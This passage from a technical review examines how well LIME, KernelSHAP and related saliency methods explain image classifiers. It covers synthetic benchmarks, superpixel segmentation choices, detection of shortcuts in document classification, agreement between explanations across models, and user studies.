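LIME did best on two of the three measures and worst on the other. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that LIME and KernelSHAP separate the bird from its surroundings but do not give the right importance to its parts. The differences in the first column are small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of 0.43 for integrated gradients.

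The experiment made the background unusually easy for LIME and KernelSHAP. Both used black as the baseline, so every patch of black background has a true attribution of zero. Most photographs do not have a background that matches the baseline. The experiment also put KernelSHAP at a disadvantage by using only 25 masks per image. A regression cannot determine separate scores for more than about 25 regions from so few samples, so KernelSHAP's results may improve with a normal number of masks.

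### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, report much less favourable results. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in 64 × 64 pixel images and trained three types of classifier to identify the class. In the simplest task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In another, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In a third, both shapes are always present and the class depends on whether their brightness changes in the same direction, so neither shape alone is enough to identify the class. The background was random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph.

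Clark and colleagues compared sixteen explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, with simple filters that process the picture without using the classifier. The results varied so much that no method was best overall. With smoothed noise, an edge-detection filter beat nearly all the methods on the task with moving shapes and the task that combined two shapes. In the example maps, LIME often produced nothing sensible for any of the three classifiers.

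The edge filter had an advantage in the task with moving shapes because Clark and colleagues had to make the shapes stand out strongly before the classifiers could learn them. But the filter succeeded even though it gives the same map for every classifier, so a high score on such tests does not prove that a method reveals anything about the classifier.

Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is related to the class. This excludes suppressor variables, which carry no information about the class by themselves but help a model cancel noise. For example, suppose an object patch has brightness x₁ = s + d, where s depends on the class and d is the lighting, and a background patch has brightness x₂ = d. A classifier can recover s by computing x₁ − x₂. If s = 1 and d = 3, the patches have brightness 4 and 3. With a black baseline, LIME without a penalty and SHAP both attribute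 4 to the object patch and −3 to the background patch, although the background patch is unimportant by this definition.

By the benchmark's definition, the score of −3 is a false positive. But blacking out the background patch would raise the classifier's output from 1 to 4, so the score describes the classifier correctly. Marginal and conditional Shapley values disagree in a similar way. A doctor looking for signs of a disease would want to ignore the background patch, while an auditor checking what the classifier depends on would need to know about it.

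PatternLocal, a method from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), corrects the coefficients from LIME or KernelSHAP to answer the doctor's question. It uses similar training images to estimate how each feature varies with the surrogate's output. In the example, x₁ rises by 1 on average when the output rises by 1, and x₂ does not change, so the corrected scores are 1 and 0. PatternLocal outperformed the other methods on XAI-TRIS, but it needs each region to represent the same thing in every image. Its score of 0 for the background patch would also hide the model's dependence on that patch from the auditor.

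### Comparing explanations with what people mark

Tests on ordinary photographs usually check whether an explanation finds the labelled object, and LIME and SHAP can do this well. In the pointing game, one such test, a map succeeds if its highest point lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports scores of 0.93 for LIME and 0.97 for KernelSHAP, compared with 0.56 for plain gradients and 0.79 for SmoothGrad. LIME used 1,000 masks and KernelSHAP 2,208, with 80 regions per picture.

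Scoring whole regions probably helps in this game, because the highest point of a gradient map can be a single noisy pixel. The advantage disappeared in a test that alters the highest-scoring pixels and tracks the classifier's output. In one version, where lower is better, LIME scored 6.37 and plain gradients 6.33.

Agreement with human markings also depends heavily on how the software divides the picture. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blood cells infected with malaria, with 96% accuracy on test images. They then selected 100 infected cells that each had a single visible sign of the parasite and marked that sign by hand. For the 85 cells that the network classified correctly, they measured the Jaccard index between the marked area and LIME's top-scoring region with each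 of four superpixel algorithms.

| Algorithm | Average overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The network was the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the segmentation. Tuning quickshift alone raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.89. But Schallner and colleagues chose all the tuned settings to maximise overlap with the marked areas, so the results show how closely LIME can be made to match human expectations, not whether Compact Watershed gives the most accurate account of the network. If the network had relied on another part of the cell, this tuning could have hidden that.

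### Segmentation and a real shortcut

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* compared nine ways of segmenting a page without using human markings as the standard. They included superpixels, rectangular grids and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. The study trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scanned pages in 16 categories and explained the model's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms.

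The table shows six of them. Consistency is again the rank correlation between runs. The insertion score is the classifier's average output as the regions are restored to a black page, from highest-scoring to lowest. Higher is better in every column.

| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
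| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The paper attributes the good results to regions that follow the structure of a document. The insertion scores support this, since text boxes did better than the plain grid. But the consistency scores suggest a simpler cause, which is having fewer regions. The plain 4 × 4 grid ignores the page layout, yet it gave the most repeatable explanations, and consistency fell as the number of regions grew. With fewer regions, LIME has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same number of masks.

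The locality weights may have added to this effect. The study used Euclidean distance with a bandwidth of only 1, so a few masks may have dominated the runs with many regions, as in Tan and colleagues' tests of LIME.

The documents also contain a real shortcut, because many pages carry identification codes specific to their category. The paper cites earlier research in which 25% to 50% of predictions relied on these codes. Covering the codes substantially lowers the accuracy of such classifiers, which confirms the codes' importance without any explanation method.

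The study checked whether LIME would reveal this shortcut on 60 pages. When LIME used text boxes as regions, the code scored highest on 15 pages. With SLIC regions, the code ranked in the top five on only five of those 15. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71, so someone looking at the usual five highlighted regions would have missed it. The study attributes this to SLIC merging the small code with the page around it, which dilutes its score.

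The comparison favours text boxes because it includes only pages where they had already found the code, so it cannot measure how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss. Text boxes also suit this particular shortcut. If a classifier relied on a stain or the colour of the paper, an explanation limited to text boxes would have no region for that feature.

### Do equally good models get the same explanation?

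In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested whether explanations agree across networks that predict equally well, as a user might expect. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They left six pretrained image networks unchanged and trained a small additional network on top of each to predict the average rating rather than a class. They repeated this training ten times per network.

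The predictions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.50 and 0.63. DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins were practically tied, at 0.63 and 0.62. Because the ratings are noisy, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.82.

Re Depaolini and Hasson explained the predictions with LIME, Grad-CAM and occlusion, which covers small squares around each pixel. When they retrained the same network, LIME's maps stayed similar, with average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88. The top 5% of the scores overlapped less, with a Jaccard index of 0.39 to 0.52. Between different networks, LIME's maps agreed weakly. Grad-CAM's agreement was low to moderate, and occlusion's was close to zero on average, except between the two closely related VGG networks.

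Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a model can predict human judgments well without revealing which cues people use. They regard such explanations as weak evidence about how the mind works. The maps may still be right about the networks, because different networks may rely on different parts of a picture. The VGG networks, for example, mostly tracked image quality. Once the researchers accounted for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity, while the other four networks' predictions were still correlated with it.

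Some of the disagreement may still come from LIME, because its surrogates had an average R² of only 0.44 to 0.60 and so missed much of each network's response. LIME's random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause, because the maps for retrained versions of one network agreed far better. However, those versions shared all their original layers, so networks trained from scratch might agree less.

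Two explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 trained models, which raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73. LIME's surrogates fitted this combined model fairly well, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. But LIME's maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by blacking out one square at a time. LIME hid about 30% of the regions at a time and filled them with the picture's mean colour. Both maps could be accurate, because they measure the model's responses to different changes.

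### What people can do with the explanations

The husky experiment is the best-known evidence that LIME can help people detect a spurious cue. But the same 27 students saw the same ten photographs twice, first without LIME's explanations and then with them, and no comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on the second viewing even without LIME.

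Other studies of LIME asked people for their opinions, as Tan and colleagues did with GLIME. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compared LIME with a modified version called LIME+. Participants (39, judging from the paper's statistics) rated LIME+ higher on all five scales, with differences from 0.45 standard deviations (curiosity) to 0.67 (trust). These ratings do not show that anyone understood the classifier better, and greater trust is harmful if the explanation is wrong.

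Studies that measure performance have produced weaker results, though the following ones tested saliency methods other than LIME and SHAP. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. Each person did six tasks, each with four images and their maps. They chose correctly 52% of the time, which is well within chance of the 50% expected from guessing, given about 300 answers. People were also about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

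*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network. The maps helped participants notice some of the image features the network responded to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite a study by Boyd and colleagues in which people tried to tell real images from fake ones. Showing them maps similar to Grad-CAM's did not change their decisions.

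*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) uses a task that is closer to what LIME and SHAP measure. Participants see an explanation of a picture, then predict the classifier's output when only a new selection of patches is visible. The study randomly assigned each participant one of three explanation methods, but did not test LIME or SHAP. The task would be a demanding test of SHAP, because the "both" and "either" detectors have identical Shapley values but respond differently when one region is missing.
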